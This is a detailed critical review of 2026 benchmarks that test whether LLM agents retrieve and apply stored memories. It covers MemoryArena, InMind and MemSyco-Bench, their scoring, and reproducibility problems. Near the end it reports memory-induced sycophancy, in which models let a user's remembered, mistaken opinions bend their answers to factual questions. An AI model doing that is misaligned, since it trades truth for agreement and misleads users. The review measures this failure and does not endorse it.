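The main score is F1 over the settings in the call. Suppose the right call has the destination Dallas, a price limit of 500 and a window seat, and the agent's call has Dallas, 500 and an aisle seat. Two of the agent's three values are right, and they cover two of the three required values, so its F1 is 67. If the agent had left out the seat, both of its values would be right and its F1 would be 80.

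| What the model receives with the request | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| Results of the best search tested | 30.7 |
| The right memories (oracle condition) | 53.8 |

Shen and colleagues take the 23-point gap between the last two rows as evidence that retrieval is the dominant bottleneck. Better retrieval could add a lot, but a model given the right memories still falls 46 points short of a perfect score, twice the loss from retrieval. Missing evidence is the largest category in their breakdown of errors, even for strong memory systems. This is consistent with the oracle result, because the model would presumably have failed some of those items even with the evidence.

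Not all of the 46 points are failures to apply a memory. Even with the right memories, the model chose the wrong tool about 12% of the time. The largest errors in filling in values came from settings that no session mentions. These should take the tool's default, but models tended to invent a plausible value. Models also truncated or garbled long values such as web addresses. Many of these mistakes would probably occur in a single session with no history.

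The paper's F1 scores are a better guide to performance than its "tool accuracy" figures. With the largest model tested, the seven memory systems have tool accuracy of 92% to 97% but F1 of only 22 to 36. The paper defines tool accuracy as the share of calls in which the tool and every value are right, but if more than 90% of calls met that standard, F1 would have to be above 90 too. The researchers gave the model the correct tool in these runs, so tool accuracy probably shows only how often the model used it. In a separate experiment that reports exact matches, only 14% to 18% of calls were right in every detail.

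By that measure, elaborate memory systems gained little over plain similarity search. A-Mem came first with 35.9, similarity search came second with 35.3, and Mem0 scored 29.0. All the runs use models from Alibaba's 2024 Qwen2.5 family. The histories contain only the 429 sessions that hold the evidence, so a memory system in real use would have more to search through. The test also stops once the model writes the tool call, without running it. *DolphinBench* (2026) later added simulated apps, such as Gmail and GitHub, in which the agent's actions have effects.

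### MemoryArena: purchases that have to fit earlier ones

In Mem2ActBench somebody else's conversations fill the memory. In MemoryArena the agent fills it with its own work. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, which they presented at the ICML conference, describe a loop between memory, agent and environment. A task consists of several subtasks, each in its own session:

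1. The memory starts empty.
2. When a subtask begins, the memory system looks for anything relevant and adds it to the agent's prompt.
3. The agent acts, for instance by searching a shop's catalogue or clicking "buy", and sees the result of each action.
4. When the subtask ends, the memory system stores a record of the actions and results, and the agent's context is cleared.
5. The next subtask begins at step 2 with the updated memory.

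The benchmark has 701 tasks, averaging about seven subtasks each. There are 150 shopping tasks, 270 group trips, 221 web searches in which each question adds a condition to the previous one, and 60 chains of results from research papers, 40 in mathematics and 20 in physics.

Each shopping task is a series of six purchases. In one task, the agent has already bought a television and a compact soundbar and now has to buy a wall mount. The instructions say that a compact soundbar goes with an articulating mount (one on a movable arm), not a low-profile mount, which goes with a Dolby Atmos soundbar, but they don't say which soundbar the agent bought. With the whole history in its context, GPT-5-mini found the earlier purchase and chose an articulating mount. With keyword search instead, the same model received the compatibility rules but no record of the soundbar's type. It noted that it didn't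 know which soundbar it had bought, and ordered a low-profile mount.

As in Mem2ActBench, the agent can tell what it needs to remember, because the rules name the types of soundbar. The task is harder than answering a question about the soundbar because the agent also has to apply the rule, compare the products that satisfy it and pick the one with the best rating or price.

He and colleagues report two main scores. The progress score is the share of subtasks passed in each task, averaged over the N tasks:

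progress = (1/N) · Σ (subtasks passed in task i / subtasks in task i)

The success rate is the share of tasks completed. If an agent tries three shopping tasks of six purchases each and gets five, three and six purchases right, its progress score is (5/6 + 3/6 + 6/6) / 3, or 78%, and its success rate is 33%. In the search and research-paper tasks, success depends only on the final subtask, so it can be higher than progress. An agent that gets only the last of eight search questions right has a success rate of 100% and a progress score of 12.5%.

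The table gives success rates in per cent for seven of the twelve set-ups. All but the last use GPT-5.1-mini as the agent.

| Set-up | Shopping | Travel | Search | Maths | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1 | 0 | 6 | 26 | 45 | 16 |
| Letta | 0 | 0 | 16 | 13 | 45 | 15 |
| Mem0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 19 | 25 | 14 |
| ReasoningBank | 0 | 0 | 10 | 23 | 25 | 12 |
| Keyword search | 0 | 0 | 28 | 23 | 45 | 19 |
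| Similarity search | 0 | 0 | 23 | 32 | 60 | 23 |
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 29 | 50 | 19 |

All twelve set-ups averaged between 12% and 23%, and none completed a group trip. The four memory systems, including a graph version of Mem0, all averaged less than the same model with its full history. The four set-ups that searched stored text averaged one to seven points more than full history did. There were only 20 physics tasks, so each one was worth one point of the average, and three of them accounted for three points of similarity search's seven-point lead.

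Memory systems helped in web search, where a task's record averages 122,000 tokens. In shopping and travel, where records are about 41,000 tokens, the model did better when it read the full record. Memory systems were also slower, taking roughly 100 to 130 seconds per subtask, compared with 74 seconds for GPT-5.1-mini with its full history.

### The "40–60%" figure

Du (2026) gives a different account of these results in the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*. Du reports that models with near-perfect LoCoMo scores fall to 40–60% on MemoryArena, and that replacing a memory system with full context cut task completion from over 80% to about 45%.

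The results from He and colleagues support neither claim. The best average success rate is 23% in the main results and 26% in a second set of runs with a stronger agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The highest in any one domain is 63%, in physics, which has only 20 tasks. The 40–60% figure may come from the progress scores in shopping, nine of which lie between 43% and 58%, but those count single purchases. No memory system reached 80% on any measure. The model also did slightly better with its full history than with any of the four memory systems, which is the opposite of what was claimed.

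Part of the survey's claim comes from the MemoryArena paper, which contrasts low scores on its own benchmark with "near-saturated" performance on LoCoMo. But the paper doesn't report LoCoMo scores for the set-ups it tested, so the size of the drop for any one system is unknown.

### Are the low scores failures of memory?

Success rates on a chain of tasks are low even when each step is fairly easy. An agent that gets 80% of purchases right will complete about 26% of six-purchase bundles. The effect is stronger in travel, where each traveller's plan has 30 slots and a group trip succeeds only if every member's plan is right. In He and colleagues' runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent with the full history satisfied 89% of the travellers' constraints and got a fifth of the individual plans entirely right, but it completed no group trips.

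Progress scores have the opposite problem, because an agent can make progress without remembering anything. Each shopping step offers five products, three of which are compatible with the earlier purchases. The right one might be the highest-rated of those three. If ratings are unrelated to compatibility, an agent that simply buys the highest-rated of all five would then be right 60% of the time.

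He and colleagues had no condition without memory, but Chen and Paracha (2026), in *Leto*, ran one. Their agent made 44% progress in shopping with no memory and 54% with its full history. Across all five domains, success rose from 10.6% to 14.8%. They define the usefulness of a memory M for a request x as

U(x, M) = y(x, M) − y(x, ∅)

where y is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, and ∅ means no memory. The result can be −1, when the agent would have succeeded without the memory and fails with it. This happened often. In shopping, Mem0 turned 7.8% of purchases from wrong to right and 11.6% from right to wrong.

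An oracle condition would show how much of the remaining failure comes from missing information. The MemoryArena paper's appendix includes an approximate one, in which the agent receives its full history plus the correct results of all earlier subtasks and short notes on how to proceed. Success rose from 1% to about 3% in shopping, from 0% to 5% in travel, from 6% to 11% in search and from 26% to 42% in maths.

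He and colleagues conclude that agents often fail to use the information they have. The results are equally consistent with the tasks being too hard for the model regardless of what it remembers. Proving a lemma from a research paper is difficult even with every earlier lemma in view. Running the same subtasks in isolation, with the needed fact stated in the instructions, would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't do this.

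The oracle also corrects reasoning mistakes, which a perfect memory system would preserve as part of the agent's record. Replacing a wrong lemma with the right one repairs earlier reasoning, so better memory could not deliver all of the 16-point gain in maths.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent's memory preserves a mistake. The web-search task is to identify a person from several clues, including that they named a location and co-wrote a particular paper. The first question asks only for someone whose first degree came from a different university from their later ones, which describes millions of people. The agent chose Barack Obama. It then looked for a location he had named, found a street named after him, and eventually gave "Barack Hussein Obama II" as its final answer with 95% confidence. The agent remembered its first guess, but the opening question was too vague to answer, and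 nothing in the later steps made the agent abandon that guess.

He and colleagues base a second argument on the travel tasks, where some constraints refer to another traveller's choice, which may itself refer to a third person's, and so on. With the full history, the agent met 48% of constraints that depended on nobody else's choice, 29% at the next level and 15% at the deepest. All the information was in the agent's context, so they rule out missing information as the cause. But a model can miss a fact in its context, as GPT-4o's 26-point loss on LongMemEval showed, and longer chains need more reasoning as well as more memory.

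Two of their examples show that both kinds of failure occur. In the first, a traveller named Jasmine wants a breakfast priced within 10% of her friend Rebecca's lunch on the third day, and with a higher rating. The lunch cost $48, so breakfast must cost between $43.20 and $52.80. With Letta, the agent received a summary of about 3,000 characters that included the price of the lunch, and picked a restaurant at $45. With the full history, it picked one at $19. This looks more like an application failure than an effect of the history's length, which is how He and colleagues explain it. The history was 20,000 characters, or about 5,000 tokens, which is short for a recent model. The second example is a retrieval failure. Letta's summary left out the group's travel dates and home city, and the agent searched for flights from the wrong city on the wrong date. The agent with the full history avoided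 this mistake.

### Do LoCoMo scores predict MemoryArena scores?

Chen and Paracha, of the cloud company DigitalOcean, come closest to a matched comparison. They ran the same systems, including their own system Leto, on LoCoMo, LongMemEval and MemoryArena.

| System | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | MemoryArena success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG over the raw history | 74.6 | 66.4 | 16.2 |
| Full history | 74.4 | 51.6 | 14.8 |
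| Leto | 71.8 | 73.2 | 18.3 |
| Mem0 | 67.9 | 69.2 | 14.8 |
| Hindsight | 65.1 | 70.0 | 11.5 |
| Letta | 51.4 | 36.6 | 18.0 |
| Zep | 41.4 | 48.0 | 10.8 |
| LangMem | 32.1 | 37.6 | 9.3 |
| Memobase | 13.2 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| No memory | 4.5 | 6.4 | 10.6 |

Every system except the agent with no memory scored lower on MemoryArena than on the two chat benchmarks, but the systems rank in a similar order. Without the last row, the rank correlation with MemoryArena is 0.75 for LoCoMo and 0.50 for LongMemEval. Most of the disagreement comes from Letta, which was sixth of nine on LoCoMo and second on MemoryArena. The two systems with the lowest LoCoMo scores, LangMem and Memobase, scored lower on MemoryArena than the agent with no memory.

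This result supports recall tests more than the results on LoCoMo-Plus, where A-Mem's large advantage over similarity search on LoCoMo almost vanished. The evidence is still thin. With nine set-ups, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.75 runs from about 0.15 to 0.95. The comparison also isn't fully matched, because the full-history agent was GPT-4o mini on the two chat benchmarks and GPT-5-mini on MemoryArena. A developer choosing between RAG, Mem0 and Letta, which all score respectably on some benchmark, would have learned little from LoCoMo about which would complete the most tasks.

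### Later runs, mostly by developers of memory systems

The table shows average success rates, in per cent, from the studies that ran MemoryArena across its domains. The last column gives the rate for the system each study's own team built.

| Study | Agent's model | Full history | RAG | Mem0 | Own system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | GPT-5.1-mini | 16 | 23 | 14 | – |
| He and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 26 | 11 (graph version) | – |
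| *Remember the Decision* | GPT-4.1-mini | 16 | 20 | 14 | 24 |
| MemoryLake | GPT-5-mini | 13.6 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 20.5 |
| Chen and Paracha | GPT-5-mini | 14.8 | 16.2 | 14.8 | 18.3 |

The third row comes from *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), which introduces a memory system called DeMem. Plain search beat the full history in four of the five runs and tied it in the other, while Mem0 did not beat it in any. Every team that built a system got the best result with its own.

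The MemoryLake row needs the most careful reading. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who wrote *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, all work for the company that makes MemoryLake, and they disclose this as a conflict of interest. They used only 30 of the 270 trips and 20 of the 221 web searches. No system completed a trip, and the only complete shopping bundle in 150 came from the agent with its full history. MemoryLake beat the best rival by one maths task out of 40, three physics tasks out of 20 and one search out of 20. The paper rightly makes no claim of statistical significance.

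Zhan and colleagues' paper is more useful for what it shows about running the benchmark. When the web-search agent gave no answer, the original code sent its entire record, about nine megabytes, to the judge. The judge failed, and the question was dropped from the results instead of being counted as wrong. Mem0 initially scored 0 out of 20 on web search because its service rejects any record over 100,000 tokens, and the agent's records were often longer. After the team truncated them, it scored 3 out of 20. MemoryLake scored 20% in one run and 15% in another on the same 20 questions. Zhan and colleagues also could not reconstruct the original web-search scores, and they note that the MemoryArena paper calls its model GPT-5.1-mini in some places and GPT-5-mini in others. The maths results are also puzzling, because the published success rates in the main results all fit a total of 31 tasks,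 although the benchmark has 40.

The travel tasks may not be useful for comparing memory systems. In *Harness the Memory*, Huang and colleagues ran them with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and every method satisfied between 2.6% and 4.0% of the constraints. Larger models satisfy many more constraints but rarely complete a trip. In Chen and Paracha's runs, Leto completed one of the 270 trips and every other system completed none.

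The newest models appear only in a test of 40 shopping tasks. In *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) compared three memory systems against using no memory, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and ran every combination three times. In their own test software, the model answers each subtask in a single reply, which GPT-4o mini scores from 0 to 1, with 0.6 as the pass mark. Their scores are therefore not comparable with the official ones.

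Average progress was 23.8% with no memory, 31.6% with Mem0 and 31.1% with Hindsight. The gain from Mem0 depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 went from 17.8% to 34.3% and Opus 4.8 from 30.6% to 37.8%, while Gemini stayed at 23%. The third system, Acontext, retrieved the most records but helped least, averaging 26.1% progress. It had retrieved two generic skill descriptions before the agent had done anything. Agents completed at most 1.4% of the tasks with any of the memory systems.

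Stronger models did not fix these low scores, but the experiment's design limits what this shows. The model saw up to three retrieved records, not the earlier conversation itself. The memory stored the model's answers without the judge's verdicts, so an early mistake could later be retrieved as a fact about what the user had bought. Waseem and colleagues also did not run a full-history or oracle condition, so their results don't show how many of the remaining failures a perfect memory would have prevented.

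## July 2026: asking for a fact and then requiring its use

When an agent buys the wrong product in MemoryArena, the score doesn't show whether the agent failed to retrieve a fact or failed to apply it. Researchers can separate these failures by testing the same stored fact twice, once with a direct question and once with an indirect request. The study of Luke, a diary companion, did this for 72 moments from real chats, and two benchmarks from 2026 do it for every item.

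Suppose a user once told an assistant about a pollen allergy. In one new session, a researcher asks, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In another, the researcher asks for a location and a packing list for a spring picnic. Keeping the sessions separate stops the answer to the question from reminding the system of the allergy. Each fact then falls into one of four groups:

| | Picnic advice allows for the allergy | Picnic advice ignores it |
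|---|---|---|
| Recalls the allergy when asked | The memory works | The system has the fact but doesn't use it |
| Doesn't recall it | Luck, or a trace of the fact that the question missed | The system has lost the fact |

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, turn the upper row into a single number:

utilization rate = facts recalled and acted on / all facts recalled

If a system recalls 900 of 1,000 facts and acts on 300 of them, its utilization rate is 300/900, or 33%. The rate excludes the 100 forgotten facts. A system that recalled only 20 facts and used 10 would score 50%, so the rate means little without the recall score.

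### A thousand preferences, stated, mentioned or implied

Feng and colleagues took 50 invented users from an existing collection and tested 20 preferences for each. They use the word "preference" broadly, to include hobbies, medical conditions and emotional difficulties. Each user's history has about 80 short conversations and 30,000 tokens. The researchers prepared three versions of it, which express the same preferences more or less openly:

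- **Explicit:** the user tells the assistant about getting hay fever every spring.
- **Incidental:** the user asks for help polishing an email, which happens to mention sneezing a lot and meeting at a tea house instead of the park.
- **Inferential:** the user describes watery eyes on windy days among the blossoms and asks for tablets that don't cause drowsiness, but never mentions an allergy.

The direct question and the indirect request are the same across all three. GPT-5 wrote both and judged the replies. For the request, it compared the system's reply with one the same model wrote without any history, and passed the system's reply if it took the preference into account in a way the other did not. A reply could pass without mentioning the preference.

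Four of the 16 systems are models that read the whole history. The other 12 search the history or keep a memory of it, and all 12 use GPT-4o mini to write the replies. The table shows results for six of the 16 systems, in per cent. The last column is the plain average of the three utilization rates.

| System | Recalled: explicit | Incidental | Inferential | Utilization: explicit | Incidental | Inferential | Average |
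|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole history | 99.3 | 49.0 | 80.4 | 82.2 | 50.8 | 62.3 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, whole history | 99.5 | 56.1 | 80.9 | 71.9 | 47.1 | 52.2 | 57.0 |
| Mem0 | 97.7 | 30.9 | 52.3 | 72.1 | 45.6 | 46.3 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o, whole history | 99.0 | 37.2 | 60.7 | 37.9 | 28.5 | 30.0 | 32.1 |
| Similarity search | 97.6 | 20.0 | 39.7 | 45.0 | 19.0 | 31.5 | 31.8 |
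| GPT-4o mini, whole history | 83.7 | 9.1 | 11.3 | 20.0 | 12.1 | 16.8 | 16.3 |

Five of these six systems recalled nearly all the preferences that users stated outright, but the share they acted on ranged from 38% to 82%. Claude did best, with an average of about two thirds. It acted on 82% of the explicit preferences it recalled but only half of the incidental ones.

Recall was also worst at the incidental level, although the inferential preferences take more reasoning. A conversation about itchy eyes and blossom is about the allergy even if nobody names it, whereas the sneezing in the email is a detail in a text about something else.

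Mem0 gave GPT-4o mini its largest gain, raising its average utilization rate from 16.3% to 54.6%. None of the other 11 search and memory systems averaged more than 36%. Mem0 condenses conversations into short facts, and a weak model may find it easier to act on one line about a pollen allergy than on 30,000 tokens of chat. Claude and Gemini probably lead because they are better models. Feng and colleagues partly credit their million-token context windows, but window size can't explain the lead, because a 30,000-token history also fits easily into the 128,000-token windows of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

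The lowest rates in the table may be no better than chance. At the incidental level, GPT-4o mini recalled 91 preferences and acted on 11 of them, or 12%. It also passed the indirect test on 133 of the 909 preferences that it failed to recall, or 15%. Some of those passes may reflect real memory, but any two replies to the same request differ, and the judge will sometimes credit the difference to the preference. A utilization rate near 15% is therefore weak evidence that the system used the preferences it recalled.

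### Are health facts harder to use?

Feng and colleagues report that systems make especially poor use of health and therapy preferences, where mistakes matter most, but their results show this only for some models. The table gives utilization rates averaged over the three levels.

| System | Health | Therapy and emotional | All five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 65.1 |
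| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 61.8 | 47.0 | 57.0 |
| Mem0 with GPT-4o mini | 44.8 | 37.9 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 15.5 | 31.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.0 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

GPT-4o recalled all 162 health preferences that users had stated outright, but acted on only 18.5% of them. This is dangerous because a user who checked whether it remembered an illness would always get the right answer, and might then trust it to take the illness into account. Claude recalled 98.8% of the same preferences and acted on 87.5% of those. The paper cites Claude's 71.3% average as a sign of severe weakness, but it is Claude's highest rate for any of the five kinds. Thirteen of the 16 systems run on GPT-4o mini, which pulls down the average for health, and the newer models do not share the problem.

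### What would have fixed Mem0's replies

In 722 cases, Mem0 recalled a preference but failed to act on it. Feng and colleagues reran these requests, first adding the conversation in which the user had revealed the preference. If the reply still failed, they added the preference itself as a plain sentence, such as "This user has a pollen allergy".

| | Explicit | Incidental | Inferential | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
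| Cases | 273 | 168 | 281 | 722 |
| Fixed by the conversation | 48.7% | 11.3% | 24.9% | 30.7% |
| Fixed only by the plain sentence | 34.8% | 69.6% | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| Fixed by neither | 16.5% | 19.0% | 14.2% | 16.2% |

They call the three outcomes retrieval, comprehension and application failures, and conclude that comprehension is the main problem. But Mem0 had already answered the direct question correctly in all 722 cases, so its store presumably held a usable note of most of these preferences. Mem0 normally gives the model such notes, not whole conversations. Returning the right note would have been much like adding the plain sentence, and the plain sentence or the conversation fixed 84% of the cases. That suggests most of the 722 were retrieval failures. The 84% may somewhat overstate their share, because some of Mem0's notes are probably vaguer than the researchers' sentence and some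 reruns will have passed by luck.

Feng and colleagues did not run this breakdown on the models that read the whole history. Those models always had the preference in their context window, so every preference that a model recalled and then ignored counts as an application failure.

### A needed memory need not resemble the request

InMind, the benchmark with the macaron request, focuses on requests that contain nothing a search could match to the relevant fact. In one case, similar to that of the puppy and the sago palms, a user mentions owning a cat and weeks later asks whether lilies, many of which are poisonous to cats, would make a good centrepiece.

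Most memory systems search their stored memories M with the request q and pass only the results to the model, so the reply is LLM(q, Retrieve(M; q)). The model may well know that lilies poison cats, but the search runs without that knowledge and misses the note about the cat. This design assumes that a search using only the request can find any memory needed to answer it, which Li and colleagues call the retrieval hypothesis. The lily example violates the hypothesis because neither the note nor the question mentions that lilies poison cats.

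To build the test, Li and colleagues sampled 3,380 passages from public sources, such as drug labels and the web pages of US food-safety and immigration agencies. Language models turned them into 1,000 candidate tasks, each with a personal fact, a direct question, an indirect request and the reason the fact matters. The researchers then removed 700 candidates in which a keyword search or a small embedding model called MiniLM could easily connect the request to the fact. Checks for contradictions with the background conversation, followed by expert review, left 113 tasks. Experts wrote another 12, bringing the benchmark to 125.

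For each task, they put the fact into the ninth of 47 chat sessions taken from a LongMemEval history, so the system processed 38 more before the test. They measured whether the system answered the direct question, whether the fact reached the model during the indirect request, and whether the reply applied it. GPT-5-mini wrote and judged all the replies. The table gives the results in per cent with the larger of two embedding models, which did better for most systems.

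| Set-up | Direct question | Fact reached the model | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fact and the request in the prompt | – | 100.0 | 84.0 |
| Profile that is always visible | 98.4 | – | 68.8 |
| Similarity search over the raw chats | 97.6 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| MemoryOS | 96.8 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| A-Mem | 100.0 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| A-RAG | 93.6 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| Mem0 | 76.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| xMemory | 91.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
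| HippoRAG 2 | 96.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 |

A-Mem recalled every fact when asked for it but applied fewer than one in ten. The systems had clearly stored most of the facts, and GPT-5-mini could make the connection in 105 of the 125 tasks when the fact was in its prompt. The systems failed to retrieve the stored facts and put them in the prompt.

The larger embedding model represents each text with 3,072 numbers instead of MiniLM's 384. It raised the share of facts that reached the model for all six memory systems, but never above 12%. Repeated searching didn't help much either. A-RAG, which can search up to 15 times before it answers, applied 7.2% of the facts. Li and colleagues use the lilies example to explain why. A search for anything about the user that could make lilies dangerous finds nothing, because no note resembles that query. Searching for "does the user keep a cat?" works, but the system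 must first identify cats among all the people and animals that lilies might harm. A stronger model might do this more reliably than GPT-5-mini did, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

### A profile that is always in view

The one design that worked doesn't use search. After each session, GPT-5-mini rewrites a text file of at most 200 lines about the user, and the whole file goes into every prompt. In the notation above, the reply is LLM(q, s), where s is the profile and does not depend on the request. The model sees the cat and the lilies together and can make the connection itself. This design scored 68.8%, more than four times the score of the best search method.

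The test suited the file, though. Its instructions told GPT-5-mini to keep facts that would change its advice or whose loss would harm or upset the user, which is close to a description of the facts in InMind. The facts worth keeping from 47 sessions also fit easily in 200 lines. After some years of use, the model would have to delete lines without knowing which ones a later request will need. Li and colleagues make this point and don't recommend the file as a product. They also note that sending a full profile with every request exposes more private information than a search does. A profile isn't enough by itself. MemoryOS keeps one too, but the needed fact reached the model in only 7.2% of its indirect requests.

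### How far to trust the 14.4%

The 14.4% applies to requests that the researchers chose because they were hard to search. Seven in ten of the original candidates contained a link that a simple search could follow, so an assistant in ordinary use should do much better. The MiniLM results are close to circular, because the researchers used MiniLM both to remove the easy tasks and to run one set of tests. The results with the larger model are more informative, and they are nearly as low.

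Several systems were also credited with applying more facts than they had received. MemoryOS was credited with applying 14.4% when only 7.2% reached the model, because a model can give the right warning without knowing anything about the user. In one case, A-RAG's search missed the tree-nut allergy, but the recipe still warned that macarons contain almonds. Such a reply should fail under the scoring rules, but the judge sometimes passed it. An expert who checked 100 of these verdicts found 15 mistakes, all of them undeserved passes.

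When Li and colleagues judged only the replies, regardless of whether the fact had reached the model, the memory systems gave the needed advice in 18% to 30% of cases, and the model that had the fact gave it in 86%. A user may care more about getting the advice than about where it came from. The memory systems' advice probably came mostly from general caution, but the study did not include a run without memory to confirm this.

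### Retrieval failures and application failures

Mem0 acted on 71% of the preferences that users stated outright in the study by Feng and colleagues, and on 6.4% of the facts in InMind. The studies used different models to write the replies, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the requests in InMind are less closely related to the facts. In the study by Feng and colleagues, a spring picnic is at least related to pollen, and the easy pairs had not been removed.

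Most of the loss in InMind is therefore retrieval failure. The fact reached the model in at most 12% of indirect requests, but when the researchers supplied it directly, the model used it five times out of six. The models in the other study had the opposite problem. They read the whole history and could name nearly all the explicit preferences, but still failed to use between 18% (Claude) and 80% (GPT-4o mini) of them.

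Application failures become less common when a better model writes the reply, as happened in the step from GPT-4o to Claude. But even a better model can't use a fact it never sees, so InMind's failures call for a different way of choosing what to show the model. Giving the model the whole history on InMind's tasks would connect the two studies, but neither tried it. The histories are about 115,000 tokens long, which many current models can read. This experiment would show how much of the always-visible profile's success comes from condensing the history and how much from skipping the search.

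A third measurement, from November 2026, shows a large loss even when retrieval is perfect. *We Are What We Remember* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes MindMem, a memory system for chatbots that play a character, and an accompanying benchmark, MemReal-Bench. A model generated the benchmark's conversations from patterns in a month of real chats. It has 511 direct questions and 310 situations in which a good reply depends on shared history. For example, a user who once said they like to be alone when upset recently mentioned being nervous before an interview, and now says they feel low. A good companion asks gently about the interview. The reply needn't recount the past, and giving the user space they once asked for also counts as using a memory.

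The table gives scores in per cent and the gap in percentage points. The gap is the score on direct questions minus the score for use. Jia and colleagues calculate it on the 176 situations that have their own direct questions, so it differs slightly from subtracting one column from the other.

| Set-up | Direct questions | Use in conversation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.0 | 8.7 | – |
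| Mem0 | 71.0 | 29.0 | 38.1 |
| SimpleMem | 72.8 | 33.9 | 35.9 |
| A-Mem | 73.4 | 34.8 | 37.0 |
| MindMem | 82.6 | 59.0 | 20.1 |
| The right memories supplied | 96.7 | 50.7 | 41.0 |

With the right memories in its prompt, the model answered almost every direct question but used the memories in about half of the situations. Shen and colleagues had found a similar limit for tool calls in Mem2ActBench, where a model with the right memories scored 53.8 out of 100.

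A system can shrink the gap by getting worse at direct questions. Jia and colleagues therefore also scored each system on only the situations where it had answered every linked question correctly, which gives something close to a utilization rate. MindMem used the memory in 62.6% of these, compared with 30% to 33% for the other three systems. These situations differed by system, and only 36 were common to all four. On those 36, MindMem led the next-best system by 19.4 points, or seven situations.

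MindMem beat even the set-up that received the right memories. Before each reply, a small model trained for this purpose reads notes on the user, the character and their relationship, picks out relevant memories, and writes a short interpretation of what the user may need. The interpretation probably explains much of the advantage, because it gives the model that writes the reply a clue to why a memory matters.

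The team then audited 100 of MindMem's 127 failures. They found 36 retrieval failures, in which the needed memory never reached the model that wrote the reply, and 64 application failures, in which the model received the memory but didn't use it. The team chose the sample to cover all five kinds of situation, and it doesn't match their shares exactly, so the split across all 127 failures may differ.

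These verdicts are less reliable than those on direct questions. In a sample of 90, the judge agreed with the majority of ten human graders on 93% of direct answers and 80% of conversational replies. The graders also agreed with one another much less about whether a reply used the fact. The team works for a company that develops the system being tested, and trained the small model with a reward based partly on another model's ratings of the replies.

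### Using a memory where it doesn't belong

All three tests reward a system for using what it remembers, but they do little to measure whether it leaves out memories when it should. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could do well on InMind by warning about everything, since unnecessary warnings don't lower its score. It would be tiresome for an assistant to mention a nut allergy when asked about train times, and worse for it to let the user's old opinions change its answers to factual questions.

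Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, test for this second error, which they call memory-induced sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. Here the user's opinion comes from an old conversation, and the new question is neutral. A user might once have said that their school taught them the Great Wall is visible from space, and later simply ask whether it is. The benchmark has five kinds of task:

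- **Facts:** the user's remark has no bearing on the answer. Liking a city doesn't make it the capital.
- **Scope:** the user likes concise writing, but a team report has its own detailed requirements.
- **Evidence:** the user has a favourite laptop, but another model has better specifications.
- **Updates:** the user's preference has changed, and the assistant should follow the new one.
- **Personalization:** the user asks for advice that ought to reflect a preference.

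The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for five set-ups that all use DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Set-up | Facts | Scope | Evidence | Updates | Personalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 74.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Whole history | 61.7 | 79.0 | 59.7 | 77.7 | 60.3 |
| Similarity search | 59.3 | 79.0 | 84.3 | 78.3 | 49.0 |
| Mem0 | 63.4 | 28.0 | 41.7 | 56.9 | 55.3 |
| A-Mem | 61.1 | 83.0 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 58.3 |

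Every kind of memory made answers to factual questions worse. The model got 74.3% right without memory and between 56% and 63% with it, including with four systems that the table leaves out. Memory also raised the share of answers that followed the user's mistaken or irrelevant remark from 18.7% to at least 32%.

Some low scores in the table have causes other than sycophancy. On the scope tasks, Mem0 was right in 28% of cases and wrongly followed the user's preference in 21%, so about half of its answers were wrong in some other way. The evidence tasks also depend on facts from the earlier dialogue, and some systems failed to retrieve them. With a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, LightMem retrieved the user's preference without the competing evidence in 89% of cases and answered none of those cases correctly.

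Retrieving more memories can lower accuracy. With Qwen3-8B, Mem0 answered 53% of the update tasks correctly when its search returned only the user's new preference, and 26% when it also returned the old one. Xiang and colleagues also examined LoCoMo, LongMemEval and two other existing benchmarks. On these, the model had the evidence but still answered wrongly in only 6% to 14% of all cases, so they barely test whether a system uses its memories sensibly. On MemSyco-Bench, 61% to 62% of the errors that Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem made came after they had retrieved the relevant memory.

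Telling a model to be careful with its memories is an unreliable fix. When Xiang and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories only where appropriate, its results on the evidence tasks improved by 31.6% with the whole history. The same instruction lowered its results on the personalization tasks by 13% to 21% across the set-ups they tried, because it made the model less likely to use memory in general, including where it should have.

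This matters for the always-visible profile, which puts all its contents into every prompt. The whole-history runs on MemSyco-Bench do the same on a larger scale and lost 13 points on factual questions. A short list of allergies and medicines might do less damage than a record of the user's opinions, but nobody has run the profile on both benchmarks.

### Should every remembered preference change the reply?

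The right behaviour is clear for an allergy, but not for many of the preferences in the study by Feng and colleagues. One user enjoys quiet mornings with tea and later asks for a gift under $40 that would make their mornings nicer. A good reply could suggest a tea infuser or a sunrise lamp, but the judge would probably fail the lamp because it ignores the tea. GPT-5 wrote these scenarios with instructions to make a preference-aware reply noticeably different from an unaware one, but being different doesn't make a reply better.

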